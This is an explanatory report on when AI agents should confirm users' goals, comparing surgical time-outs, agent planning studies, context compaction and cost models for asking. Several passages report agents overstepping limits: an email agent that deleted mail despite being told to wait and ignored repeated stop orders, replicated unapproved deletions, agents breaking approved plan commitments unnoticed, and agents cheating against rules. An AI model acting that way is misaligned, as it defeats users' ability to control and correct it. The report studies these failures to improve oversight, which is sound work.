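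When practitioners in these interviews did review a plan, they often checked whether the agent had understood the request, not whether its technical approach would work. They may therefore be better at catching misread goals than other flaws.

Felder and colleagues then built a review tool that highlights a plan's assumptions and lets developers comment on individual parts. The 16 developers averaged 18 minutes reviewing and revising a plan with it, compared with 8 minutes in the ordinary plan mode. They made more corrections to what the software should do (15, compared with 7) and were more willing to let the agent carry out the plan. But they did not score significantly better on a short quiz about the plan and the code. With so few developers, the quiz could have missed a real improvement, but the result still suggests that a better display may increase people's confidence more than their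 understanding.

None of these experiments tested whether people notice when an agent misreads a goal of their own. The researchers supplied the tasks, so participants had to compare a plan with somebody else's instructions. A sales manager who wants her old records archived is more likely to notice the word "delete" in a plan than a volunteer who read about the records a minute earlier. But she may also expect the plan to match what she meant and misread "delete" as "archive".

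## Which misread goals would a confirmation catch, and which would it miss?

The case for borrowing the time-out is an analogy: if surgical teams sometimes catch a wrong plan by stating it before the incision, users should sometimes catch a misread goal when an agent states it before starting. Without a direct test on people's own tasks, the next best approach is to list what a confirmation needs to work and compare surgery with agents on each point.

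### The argument, link by link

A confirmation prevents an error only if all of these are true:

1. The error already exists when the confirmation takes place.
2. Somebody taking part knows the right answer or can look it up.
3. The statement makes the error visible.
4. That person notices the error and objects.
5. The work that follows conforms to the corrected statement.

As an invented example, suppose the five conditions hold for 80%, 90%, 70%, 60% and 80% of misread goals, with each percentage taken from the goals that met all the earlier conditions. The confirmation then prevents 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8, or about 24%, of the misread goals, although no single condition fails more than 40% of the time. The experiment in Mainz measured only the fourth condition, because the surgeons made sure an error was present and read it aloud.

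A check that prevented a quarter of misread goals would still be worthwhile, because agents misread goals so often. If they do so in one of every five coding sessions, the check would prevent an error in about one session in 20. Users who regularly see the check work also have more reason to keep reading it than surgeons, who rarely see a time-out prevent an error.

A confirmation of the opening request comes too early to catch misreadings of later messages. In the sessions that Tang and colleagues studied, programmers typically sent three messages when working in a code editor and five on the command line, and they often refined the request as they went.

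Agents have a clear advantage on the second link, because the user normally knows what they wanted. The exception is a user passing on someone else's request, such as a developer working from a customer's bug report.

Surgery is stronger on the third link because a consent form exists before the time-out, carries the patient's signature and doesn't depend on the surgeon's memory. An agent's statement of the goal comes from the same model that may have misread the request. The user's original message is an independent record, but its wording is often the cause of the misreading. Software can supply a better record for some details. *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026) proposes that the user's own selections, such as particular files or a named destination, should limit what the agent can do, and that a separate program should refuse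 anything outside them. Those selections would work like a consent form for where the agent may act, but they can't establish what the user meant by "clean up".

On the fourth link, users have an advantage over surgical teams because they have no superior to fear, but a disadvantage because they have no colleagues to catch what they miss. People can also defer to an agent without a hierarchy, since those in one of the plan experiments trusted most of the agent's flawed plans.

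### Errors that a confirmation would probably catch

A confirmation can catch an agent that has picked the wrong object, but only if the agent looks up the object before asking. In Anthropic's example, a user told an agent to "cancel my job" and the agent picked the job with the most similar name. If it had asked, "Cancel the job called 'nightly-test', started by Maria?", the user would probably have noticed a colleague's name. The user would have approved "You want me to cancel your job" at once, because it only repeats the request.

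A confirmation can catch a goal with the wrong scope. One developer in Tang and colleagues' logs wanted a minimal database change to allow empty values in a single column. The agent turned it into a full migration, a much larger procedure for changing the structure of a database. A plan with several steps for a one-line change would have looked wrong immediately. A number can also reveal the wrong scope, as in "delete 14 branches on the shared server".

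**A confirmation would catch a wrong assumption if the agent states it.** The user who asked why slide 2 was in landscape format only wanted an explanation. If the agent had first said "You want the whole presentation changed to portrait", the user would have seen that it had taken the question for a complaint.

In all these cases, part of the statement contradicts what the user has in mind, in words the user can understand, so the error should be easier to spot than a dangerous line of code. Even so, the teams in Mainz challenged only 44% of wrong operations, which resembled the right ones. The judgment that a confirmation would probably catch these errors therefore assumes that the user reads it attentively.

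### Errors that it would probably miss

A confirmation would miss a misread goal if the agent just repeated the user's ambiguous word. The developer who asked, "could we paginate?" wanted separate pages but got a single page that loaded more items as the user scrolled. If the agent had first asked, "You'd like me to add pagination, right?", the developer would have said yes, and both would have thought they agreed. Describing the result ("more items will load as the user scrolls") would have exposed the difference.

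A confirmation can miss a detail that the restatement leaves out. Sikes and Sreedharan give the example of a bank customer who asks a chatbot to pay the rent. The customer expects it to schedule a credit card payment for the end of the month. Instead, the chatbot pays immediately from the customer's bank account, which empties the account and triggers overdraft fees. "You want me to pay your rent" would have been an accurate restatement. Sikes and Sreedharan formally define a user's stated goals as misaligned if some sequence of actions achieves all of them but not everything the user wanted. The customer could catch this kind of error if the chatbot presented a plan that named the account and the payment date, but not if it listed only the stated goals.

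A confirmation can miss an assumption that the agent doesn't know it made, because a plan can't mention a risk that the agent hasn't recognised. The developer who lost user accounts while adding passwordless login might have seen a step such as "update the login configuration", with nothing to suggest that it would affect existing accounts. Practitioners interviewed by Felder and colleagues described similar gaps. One described an agent's plan that depended on a connection blocked by a network restriction, which appeared only deep in another team's documentation. Another said that some constraints existed only "in someone's head".

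Felder and colleagues' review tool tries to reduce this problem by having the agent reread its finished plan and list any unstated assumptions. Developers rated their ability to judge a plan's assumptions 3.8 out of 5 with the tool and 3.1 with the ordinary plan mode. These ratings are for the whole tool and don't show that developers found more wrong assumptions. Rereading the plan also can't reveal facts the agent never had.

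A confirmation can miss a request that was itself mistaken. Suppose the sales manager asks an agent to archive every customer who has not ordered since 2022, forgetting that customers with service contracts never place orders. The agent understands and restates the request correctly, and she approves it. The user's knowledge is normally the main advantage that confirming a goal with an agent has over a surgical time-out, but here it is the source of the error. Surgery has the same problem when a mistake precedes the time-out, and PSNet warns that many wrong-site errors would occur even if staff followed the protocol fully. An agent could do better by checking the data and reporting that 40 of the customers paid an invoice last month, but that goes beyond confirming what she said.

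A confirmation would miss a preference that the user forms only on seeing the result. Tang and colleagues note that developers often change direction once they see what an agent has produced. A user can sincerely approve "a simple homepage with large photos" and then dislike the page. The agent did not misread the goal, so asking about it would not have helped, but showing an early draft would have.

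Nobody has counted how many misread goals a confirmation would catch and how many it would miss. The 44% that Tang and colleagues attributed to missing information could fall into either group, depending on whether the agent states its guess or only repeats the user's words.

### An agent that forgot to ask

Even a correct confirmation can fail later if the agent loses track of it. The best-known case is from February 2026, when Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, had an agent sort her email. She used OpenClaw, which is open-source and runs on the user's computer. According to her post, which Willison (2026) reproduces, she told it to suggest what to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to." It began deleting emails anyway. Her screenshots show her telling it to stop three times in three minutes while it kept deleting, and she had to run to the computer to stop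 it.

Yue blamed compaction, in which the software replaces the earlier conversation with a summary when a long task approaches the limit of the model's context window (the amount of text it can process at once). Her instruction had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and she said the instruction was lost.

The deletion is well documented, but the explanation comes from Yue, and the extent of the damage is unclear. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reports that the agent deleted the entire inbox, but one command in the screenshots targets emails older than 15 February that were not on a list to keep. Compaction could explain why the agent started deleting, but not why it ignored the later orders to stop.

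Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tested her explanation by recreating the task. An agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, reviewed an inbox with the instruction "don't act until I tell you to". After compaction, it received a message such as "continue", which did not authorise deletion. The two middle rows below are calculated from the published totals.

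| Situation | Sessions | Sessions with unapproved deletions |
|---|---|---|
| Before compaction | 100 | 0 |
| After compaction, instruction missing from the summary | 75 | 28 (37%) |
| After compaction, instruction kept in the summary | 25 | 2 (8%) |
| After compaction, user repeats the instruction | 100 | 13 (13%) |

The result strongly supports Yue's explanation, but a reminder is not a complete remedy. The agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions when the user repeated the instruction. In one session that Wang and colleagues describe, the summary had changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional emails and spam, so a reminder would have conflicted with the summary's wrong description of the goal. The 100 sessions came from only 20 starting points and one model, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere.

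### What long tasks lose

When a coding agent's session is compacted into a summary, the summary seems to preserve what the user wants built much better than the limits on how to build it. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract 269 instructions from 44 real coding sessions and check whether the next summary kept them. The summaries dropped 6% of the instructions about what the software should do, but 36% of those about how the agent should work and 37% of those about what it should leave alone.

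Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task. It can also recover much of the goal from its unfinished work, but a limit such as "don't touch the invoices" may exist only in the conversation. So if the sales manager adds that limit while approving a plan, the agent is more likely to lose it than the goal.

The losses also accumulate, because each summary draws on the one before. In a separate test with three rules against cheating, the first summary omitted about one rule on average and the tenth about two. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped an average of 0.5 rules per summary, while GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.7. Both are older models, and newer ones may do better.

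Estimates of the overall loss vary widely. Agents in the real sessions kept 81% of all instructions, while the systems that Wang and colleagues tested kept 17% on average. Wang and colleagues mostly used smaller models and inserted instructions into long conversations about other things, so the 81% is probably closer to what users of a good coding agent experience. Neither figure shows how often a lost instruction leads to harm. In the cheating test, agents began to break the rules before the first compaction, so forgetting can't have started the cheating.

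Software can prevent much of this loss. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each of the user's messages, keep a separate list of lasting instructions and add that list to every summary. The list captured over 90% of the instructions, and compliance in their tests rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%.

Forgetting is probably not the main reason agents break instructions. Tang and colleagues attributed 4% of programmers' complaints to lost context and 36% to agents not following an instruction they had clearly received. Those labels are uncertain, but the difference is large. Long tasks can also go wrong for reasons unrelated to memory. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes a test in which agents ran a simulated vending machine business. Every model had some runs that collapsed, and the collapses were not clearly linked to the context window filling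 up.

### Why a sincere confirmation doesn't bind the agent

An agent's accurately stated plan describes what the model would do given the text it has at that moment. Approval adds to that text but doesn't determine the later steps, because the model chooses each action based on everything it has read by then, including error messages, files and its own earlier work. The approved plan constrains the agent only if the model keeps following it or other software enforces it.

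Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, examined 21,120 attempts by an agent to fix software bugs. In most of them, the agent's instructions included a plan, normally to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, fix it and test the fix. Some models skipped or reordered steps, and how closely they followed the plan depended on the model and the difficulty of the bug. Repeating the plan every five steps reduced the violations and led to more successful fixes. These plans were general working methods, not goals that a user had approved, but they had the same weakness as approved goals because nothing forced the agent to follow them.

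Felder and colleagues tracked more directly whether agents kept to approved plans. After the 16 developers accepted their plans, agents carried out all 32 without further help. The developers had added 51 commitments that the researchers could trace, and the agents kept 42 of them (82%). They kept 11 of 18 with the ordinary plan mode and 31 of 33 with the new review tool. The two sets of commitments differed, so the gap is not a fair measure of the tool.

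The broken commitments follow the same pattern as compaction. Six of the nine concerned planned tests, final checks or staged delivery. Only one was clearly a missing feature, an interface for restoring deleted items. So an agent that accepts "archive, don't delete" will probably archive, but is less likely to carry out "check with me after the first ten".

The final test results would not have alerted the developers, because all 32 programs passed every test the researchers had written for the required behaviour. One program passed even though the agent had stopped after the server side and never made the planned changes to the website and mobile app.

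An agent can know the right goal and still fail to pursue it. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) simulated an investment fund whose agent had to choose low-emission stocks at first and later switch to maximising profit. In one version, newer models took over from a weaker model after the switch was due. Most recognised that profit was now the goal and invested new money accordingly, but did not sell the low-emission stocks they had inherited. They would presumably have stated the goal correctly if asked to confirm it.

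In the same study, newer models given one fixed goal from the beginning kept to it almost perfectly for 30 steps, despite messages urging them to abandon it. Models had more trouble when the goal changed partway through. When the researchers reversed the instructions, two of the models, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, consistently continued with the old goal. All these models date from 2025 or earlier.

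Sometimes a plan is right but leaves the important decision for later. In the experiment by He and colleagues, the plan for a trip to Japan was sound, but only 6% of attempts succeeded when the agent carried it out alone. The plan included a step for choosing an itinerary, and the agent usually chose one that did not match the request. When users could step in at that point, about 23% of attempts succeeded. Approving the plan could not have caught the error, because the agent had not yet chosen an itinerary.

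### A cheap filter or false reassurance?

Supporters of confirmation can accept all these failures and still argue that the check saves time. Reading a one-sentence confirmation might take a user ten seconds. If agents misread one goal in five and the user catches a third of those, each catch takes 15 readings, or two and a half minutes. Many misread goals take longer than that to fix. One practitioner told Felder and colleagues that they had skipped a section of a plan and that reading it would have saved 30 minutes later.

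Users already prompt most corrections. Among the problems that Tang and colleagues could see were resolved, the agent corrected only 3% on its own and 91% after the programmer objected. A confirmation can be useful without catching every error, because it moves some of those objections earlier, when less work has to be redone.

The opposing view is that approval makes people less careful afterwards. One practitioner barely reviewed the finished code because "I already saw it in the markdown [plan] before". Such a light review would be reasonable if agents always followed approved plans, but sometimes they don't.

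A confirmation can catch many misread goals and still leave more undetected overall if it makes the user inspect the finished work less carefully. Suppose a user who only inspects the finished work finds 80% of misread goals and misses 20%. With a confirmation, the user catches 40% at the start, but the later inspection finds only 60% of the rest. The user now misses 0.6 × 0.4, or 24%. Nobody has measured whether users become this much less careful. In this example, the confirmation increases the total missed only if the later inspection finds less than two-thirds of the remaining misread goals.

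For short tasks whose results the user will look at anyway, the more convincing view is that a confirmation catches some misread goals with little effort. False reassurance is a greater danger in long or unsupervised tasks, where the agent has more chances to depart from the plan and the user may never inspect the result.

Confirmation can also change who takes the blame. Felder and colleagues write that once a developer accepts a plan, it becomes "a record of what the developer allowed to proceed". The record is useful for checking the work against what was agreed, but a company could also use it to argue that the user had authorised the mistake. Yue had not approved any deletion and had told her agent to wait, yet she called the incident her "rookie mistake". None of these studies tested whether approval shifts blame. Blaming the user would be fair if they approved a plan to "delete" records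 they wanted to "archive", but not if the plan was only to "clean up the old records", because they could not have found the error by reading it.

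## When should an agent ask for confirmation, and how should the check be designed and tested?

A confirmation takes some of the user's time on every task, but it helps only when the agent has misread the goal and the user notices. An agent should therefore ask when

q × d × L > c

Here q is the chance that the agent has misread the goal, and d is the detection rate, the share of misread goals that the user notices and corrects at this point. L is the loss that the correction avoids, and c is the loss from asking. L and c must be in the same unit, such as minutes of the user's time.

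Suppose an agent misreads 10% of a user's requests, correcting a misreading at the start saves 60 minutes, and reading and answering the confirmation takes 2 minutes. If the user detects 54% of misread goals, the detection rate for planted errors in Mainz, the confirmation saves an average of 3.2 minutes (0.10 × 0.54 × 60), which is more than the 2 minutes it takes. If the user detects only 13.6%, the detection rate for dangerous commands among Anthropic's testers, it saves an average of 0.8 minutes, which is less than it takes. The confirmation breaks even when the user detects 33% of misread goals.

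Both detection rates come from other tasks and are only illustrative. The table shows how large the avoidable loss must be for asking to be worthwhile, again assuming a 10% chance of a misreading.

| Time the confirmation takes | User detects 54% | User detects 13.6% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 37 minutes | 147 minutes |
| 10 seconds | 3 minutes | 12 minutes |

Cutting the confirmation from two minutes to ten seconds helps more than raising the detection rate from 13.6% to 54%, as long as the short version still reveals the error.

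Users may also detect a smaller share of errors as confirmations multiply, as apparently happened with Anthropic's testers. Suppose a user gives an agent ten tasks a day. Two are vague, each with a 30% chance of being misread, and eight are clear, each with a 5% chance. If the agent confirms all ten and the user, growing tired, detects only 30% of the errors, the confirmations save 18 minutes and take 20. If it confirms only the two vague tasks and the user detects 54%, they save 19 minutes and take 4.

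The rule leaves out false alarms, in which a user "corrects" a goal that the agent had understood, as some people did when they edited sound plans. If this happens in 5% of the cases where the agent had understood the goal and wastes ten minutes each time, it would reduce the benefit by about 0.45 minutes per confirmation and would not change the answer in either example.

L is often smaller than the full damage, because the user might have noticed the mistake soon anyway. L may be a minute for an email that the user will read before sending, but for a deletion without a backup it is the value of the data. Rare disasters can dominate the average. For example, if 99 misreadings in 100 waste ten minutes each and the other wastes 100 hours, the average loss is about 70 minutes.

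### Estimating the chance, the loss and the cost

The agent's own estimate of q is probably the weakest part of the calculation. An agent can rate how much a request leaves open, but Matsnev lists overconfidence among the main limitations of such ratings. A fixed threshold, such as asking whenever the rating reaches 0.5, also ignores the size of the possible loss. Under the rule, the threshold should be c ÷ (d × L). With a two-minute confirmation and 54% detection, an agent should ask if the chance of a misreading is above 37% when the loss would be ten minutes, and above 0.6% when it would be ten hours.

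Agents don't make this adjustment on their own. Ji and colleagues found that they asked about as rarely when a mistake could do wide damage as when it couldn't. Developers can partly make up for this with software that recognises commands that delete data, send messages or spend money, and requires confirmation before they run. The software can't determine what the user meant by "old", however.

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) built an agent that makes a fuller version of the calculation, described in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*. A language model lists several things the user might have meant and scores how well each fits the conversation. It then simulates the user's answers to a possible question and estimates how much each answer would improve the agent's next action. The agent asks only if the expected improvement over acting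 immediately outweighs the burden of asking and answering.

In a test of household planning, this agent satisfied 56% to 59% of the user's preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask clarifying questions, while asking roughly a fifth as many questions. It also scored about six percentage points higher than an agent that always asked. When users could easily correct the result afterwards, the calculation often favoured acting first. Ordinary reasoning models did worse, and they generally asked fewer questions when they had more time to reason.

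Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, applied the same principle to four settings, including flight booking and medical diagnosis. Their agent did at least as well as the best agents with hand-tuned confidence thresholds. But in the household test, the user was a language model that knew the intended meaning. The results support asking selectively, but they don't show how much a real confirmation would catch, because a real user may approve without reading.

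Asking has a greater downside when one person supervises several agents, because answering one agent delays the answers to the others. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models this situation. In each period, an agent can search existing records for a missing detail, do work that doesn't depend on it, or ask the person. The person is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period.

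Searching first can spare the person an interruption, but each failed search makes the next less likely to succeed. If the records contain the detail half the time, and a search finds it half the time when it is there, the first search has a 25% chance of success. The chance falls to 17% after one failure and 10% after two. An agent with other work to do may do better to ask early, since it can do that work while it waits. In simulations, a schedule that accounted for how pairs of tasks delay each other had an average cost 18% to 31% lower than three common rules for when to ask. The simulations assumed that the person always answers correctly.

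### A model of when users should check

A user can also check the work partway through a task. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) calculated when this would save time. They first watched eight people use existing agents for five tasks each, such as booking travel, turning invoices into a spreadsheet and playing Overcooked, a cooking game. In four of the five tasks, participants checked only when the agent had finished, which seven of the eight disliked.

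Participants usually handled mistakes in the same four steps, which Zhou and colleagues call confirmation, diagnosis, correction and redo. They compared the result with what they wanted. If it was wrong, they went through the agent's actions from the beginning until they found the first mistake, then told the agent how to fix it. The agent redid the work from that point. Participants reached diagnosis in 35 of the 40 trials and correction in 33.

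The scheduling model uses this pattern to choose when to interrupt the user. Suppose the user has confirmed everything up to step i, and the software is considering step j for the next check. The expected time for checks and repairs from then on is:

T(i, j) = confirm + P(no error) × T(j) + Σ P(first error at m) × [diagnose steps i + 1 to m + correct + redo steps m to j + T(m − 1)]

The sum covers every step m at which the first error could have occurred. T(j) is the expected time remaining after step j if the software chooses all later checks optimally, and T(m − 1) is the expected time remaining after the step before the error. The software works backwards from the end of the task and picks the checks that minimize the expected time.

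For example, suppose an agent makes 12 image edits, each taking ten seconds, and gets the second one wrong. If the user checks only at the end, the agent has to redo 11 edits, which takes 110 seconds. If the user also checks after the fourth edit, the agent has to redo only three, which takes 30 seconds. That saves 80 seconds, enough time for several short checks. But if the mistake is in the last edit, the earlier checks only waste time.

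Reliable agents need fewer checks. In a simulated 16-step task, the best schedule had a check after nearly every step when the agent got 70% of steps right, but only a single check at the end when it got 99% right.

Zhou and colleagues then tested the schedule with 48 people, who supervised a simulated agent in three kinds of task. Each person did every kind of task once with checks along the way and once with a check only at the end, plus one extra trial without an error. The end-only times given below for each kind of task are calculated from the published savings.

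| Task | Check only at the end | Checks along the way | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 273 seconds | 225 seconds | 17% |
| Image editing | 233 seconds | 216 seconds | 7% |
| Cooking game | 314 seconds | 265 seconds | 16% |
| All tasks | 265 seconds | 229 seconds | 14% |

People spent more time on checks in total, but each check took 38% less time because it covered only the latest steps. They also spent 17% less time on diagnosis and 22% less on redoing work. Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred the intermediate checks, and 77% disagreed that the checks disrupted their work.

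The time saved depended on when the error occurred. Intermediate checks cut the total time by about 29% when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. The result for early errors is the most relevant to confirming intent, because a misread goal exists before the first step. It suggests that checking the goal before the work starts could save the most time. But participants in this experiment checked completed steps, not a statement of the goal, and the errors were slips in execution, such as failing to replace an out-of-stock item.

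The experiment also favoured frequent checks. Six of each person's seven trials contained an error, so participants had good reason to pay attention. The schedule assumed that the agent had an 87.5% chance of getting each of the eight shopping steps right, which gives it a 34% chance of finishing without a mistake. The settings for the other two tasks imply similar odds. An agent that is much more reliable on short tasks like these would need fewer checks, and the time saved would shrink.

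The more serious weakness is that the scheduling model has no equivalent of d. Zhou and colleagues assume that a user who checks a faulty step will recognise the fault, but participants missed an error in five of the 40 trials in their first study. A missed error does extra harm under this schedule because the software then treats every step up to that check as correct. A user who notices a problem later will look for its cause in the wrong part of the work.

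The schedule also minimises only time. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions account for money and other risks, and that developers consider compulsory checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is.

### Moving questions to the planning stage

In their survey of 21 agent systems, Wang and colleagues propose moving clarification into the planning stage. Before starting, the agent would look for ambiguities in the request and permissions that might be too broad, and ask the user about them. The user is already thinking about the task at that point, and would face fewer interruptions later. They have not built or tested this proposal.

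There is good evidence for the timing, however. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had agents make more than 6,000 attempts at 84 tasks, each with one piece of information missing. A script supplied the missing information at a chosen point, worded as an afterthought from the user. The table gives the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded, for the set of tasks where timing mattered most.

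| When the information arrived | Missing goal | Missing input, such as a data source |
|---|---|---|
| In the original request | 80% | 57% |
| After 10% of the work | 78% | 46% |
| After 30% | 50% | 36% |
| After 50% | 44% | 36% |
| After 70% | 39% | 32% |
| After 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

An early answer about the goal was almost as good as a complete request, but an answer 70% of the way through the task didn't help. Each column covers at most 28 combinations of task and model, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. The drop from 78% to 50% is large, and it makes sense because an agent with the wrong goal bases all its later work on it.

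Agents left to decide when to ask questions asked too late or not at all. In 300 further sessions, GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52%, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, typically halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Newer models may have better timing, but a developer can avoid the problem by requiring confirmation at the start.

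An agent can't ask some questions before it starts. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* describes a study in which an agent had to work out whether annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium would save a family money. The agent assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, and only two participants noticed. It could hardly have asked about residency before it saw that the aquarium's website offers a resident price. An agent that confirms the goal at the start therefore still needs a check before an irreversible action.

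### Five designs and the evidence for them

The wording of a confirmation and the kind of answer it requires could matter as much as its timing. The table lists five plausible designs and separates the results of tests with AI agents from inferences from hospital studies.

| Design | Tested with agents | Inferred from hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no approval | Testers approved most dangerous commands; participants trusted most flawed plans | Teams that only had to listen and agree missed almost half of planted errors |
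| Choice between readings | No test of whether users catch more misread goals | No direct evidence |
| User supplies the key detail | Large gains, but software played the user | Patients can agree to a wrong name, so staff should ask them to state their own |
| List of assumptions and irreversible effects | Unclear for assumptions, better for a stated consequence | No measured effect on detection |
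| Second reviewer | Software blocked most dangerous commands, but nobody tested it on misread goals | A second nurse added about half of what an independent check would |

Yes-or-no approval is the easiest design to build, but it has performed the worst. An agent that gets a "no" also doesn't learn what to do instead. Four of the 12 participants in the aquarium study wanted to suggest an alternative when the agent asked them to approve an action.

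Asking the user to choose between interpretations, such as "archive, delete or merge?", shows them where the interpretations differ, but it helps only if the right one is on the list. It can also make inattention more harmful. If an agent understands 90% of requests, a user who always clicks "yes" gets the right task 90% of the time, whereas a user who picks at random from three interpretations gets it a third of the time. If the agent always lists its own guess first, careless users will learn to pick the first option without reading the others, just as they would click "yes". This design therefore makes most sense when the agent has two or three interpretations that are about equally likely.

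The evidence that a correct answer helps is strongest for checks that ask the user to supply a detail. It includes Gulati and colleagues' experiment and *SWE-Clar*, in which agents working on freelance software projects did far better after questioning a simulated client. Neither test shows that real people would supply the right detail, but a user has to think about the records to type which ones should be deleted. Similarly, surgeons and anaesthetists in Auckland seem to have taken part more when the wall-mounted checklist gave them lines of their own.

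But agents often don't notice which detail is missing, so developers would have to set some questions in advance, such as asking the user what to delete before any large deletion. Answering takes more effort than a click, so these questions suit tasks where L is large.

The evidence on listing assumptions is less encouraging. In a later experiment in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, 12 people judged whether an agent's finished work was correct. They were right 77% of the time when the display listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and 73% of the time when it didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When they wrongly accepted a faulty result, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the list and 3.6 without it. The list put green ticks beside requirements the agent counted as met, which may have reassured people even when the agent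 was wrong.

The participants reviewed finished work, so a list of assumptions might work better before a task, when none of its items are ticked. Ghosh and colleagues' two analyses gave different results on this. Participants who answered one question about assumptions and another about what would happen if a step failed rated this combination the most helpful, but they were not the most accurate in either analysis. Developers should therefore not choose a design by asking users which one they find helpful.

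Hossain and colleagues' experiment better supports stating the consequence of an action, although their improved prompt also gave people more facts. A short confirmation should probably start with what the user can't undo and leave out routine assumptions.

A second AI model can review the agent's restatement without taking the user's time. It could flag a plan to "delete" records when the user's message says "archive". But Wang and colleagues point out that a vague request is a poor standard to check against, and that no model can supply a preference the user never expressed. Hidden instructions in a file or web page might mislead both the agent and the reviewer.

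A human colleague could know things the message leaves out. Judging by the anaesthetists in Mainz, a colleague who knows the project would be more useful than one who only reads the same request, but this is an inference from surgery.

On this evidence, an agent should skip the confirmation for small tasks that are easy to undo. For larger ones, it should state the action, the objects and any permanent effect in one or two sentences, and ask for a missing detail if a mistake would be serious. The sales manager would see "This will permanently delete 1,312 customers and their invoices" and a box where she writes what should happen to those records. Each part has some support, but nobody has tested the combination.

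### How to test a confirmation step

Researchers could test such a design by planting misread goals in the agent's confirmation checks, much as the surgeons in Mainz planted errors in time-outs. The participants should be people using an agent for their own work, because they know what they want and care about the result. The test could run for six weeks.

1. Participants agree beforehand that a few confirmations will contain a deliberate mistake. They don't know when or how often.
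2. The software picks about one confirmation in 25 at random and changes one thing in it, such as the action, the object, the scope or a limit the user set.
3. The participant approves, corrects or rejects the statement as usual.
4. Before the agent does anything, the software reveals the change and restores the original statement, whether or not the participant objected. The agent never receives the false goal.
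5. The software records the answer and the time it took, for altered and unaltered statements alike.

The planted mistakes should resemble real ones. Zhou and colleagues based theirs on failures they saw in working agents, and the logs of programmers' complaints would be a good source of misread goals. The planted mistakes also have to be rare, or people will read more carefully than they ordinarily do. If an agent already misreads 10% of requests, planting errors in another 4% changes users' expectations only a little.

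Revealing each mistake may make participants more careful, so the test could overstate how often people normally notice mistakes. Researchers still have to reveal them, because otherwise somebody's agent might act on a false goal. They could estimate the effect by checking whether participants read more slowly after learning of a mistake.

Researchers also need to measure the false-alarm rate, the share of correct statements that people reject. Ghosh and colleagues included two sound plans among their five to do this. With real tasks, a user could object to an unaltered statement because the agent had misread the goal or because the user had changed their mind, so the software would have to ask which it was.

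To compare two designs, researchers would randomly assign participants to one or the other. Suppose the ordinary design has a detection rate of 54% and the new one is expected to reach 70%. With 80% power and a 5% risk of a false alarm, the formula used for the time-out redesign gives 140 planted errors in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.54 × 0.46 + 0.70 × 0.30] ÷ (0.70 − 0.54)²

A slightly more exact version gives 143, so a sensible target is about 145 trials per group. Someone who sees 25 confirmations a week would meet about one planted error a week, or six in the whole test. If every trial were independent, the test would need about 25 people per group. But a careful reader tends to be careful every time. If the correlation between one person's trials is 0.2, the researchers need 1 + 5 × 0.2 = 2 times as many trials, or about 50 people per group.

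A test of this size would also be roughly large enough to detect approval fatigue. Fifty people would meet about 150 planted errors in the first three weeks and 150 in the last three, which could show whether the share they catch falls from 54% to about 38%. Detecting a smaller decline would need a longer or larger test. Six weeks is also short compared with the years it takes for time-outs to become routine, so a company that adopts the design should keep planting occasional errors.

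Some tasks, again chosen at random, should have no confirmation. Researchers could then compare how many misread goals remain, with and without confirmation, after users have inspected the finished work. This would show whether approving a goal makes people inspect the result less carefully. Planted errors can't be used to test this because the software corrects them before the agent starts.

The results would replace the borrowed detection rates in the rule for deciding whether to ask. In the example with a two-minute confirmation, asking is worthwhile if users detect more than 33% of misread goals. If they detected 54% in the equivalent of 145 independent trials, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 46% to 62%, so asking would clearly be worthwhile. If they detected 40%, the interval would run from about 32% to 48%, which includes 33%, so the researchers would need more trials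 to decide.
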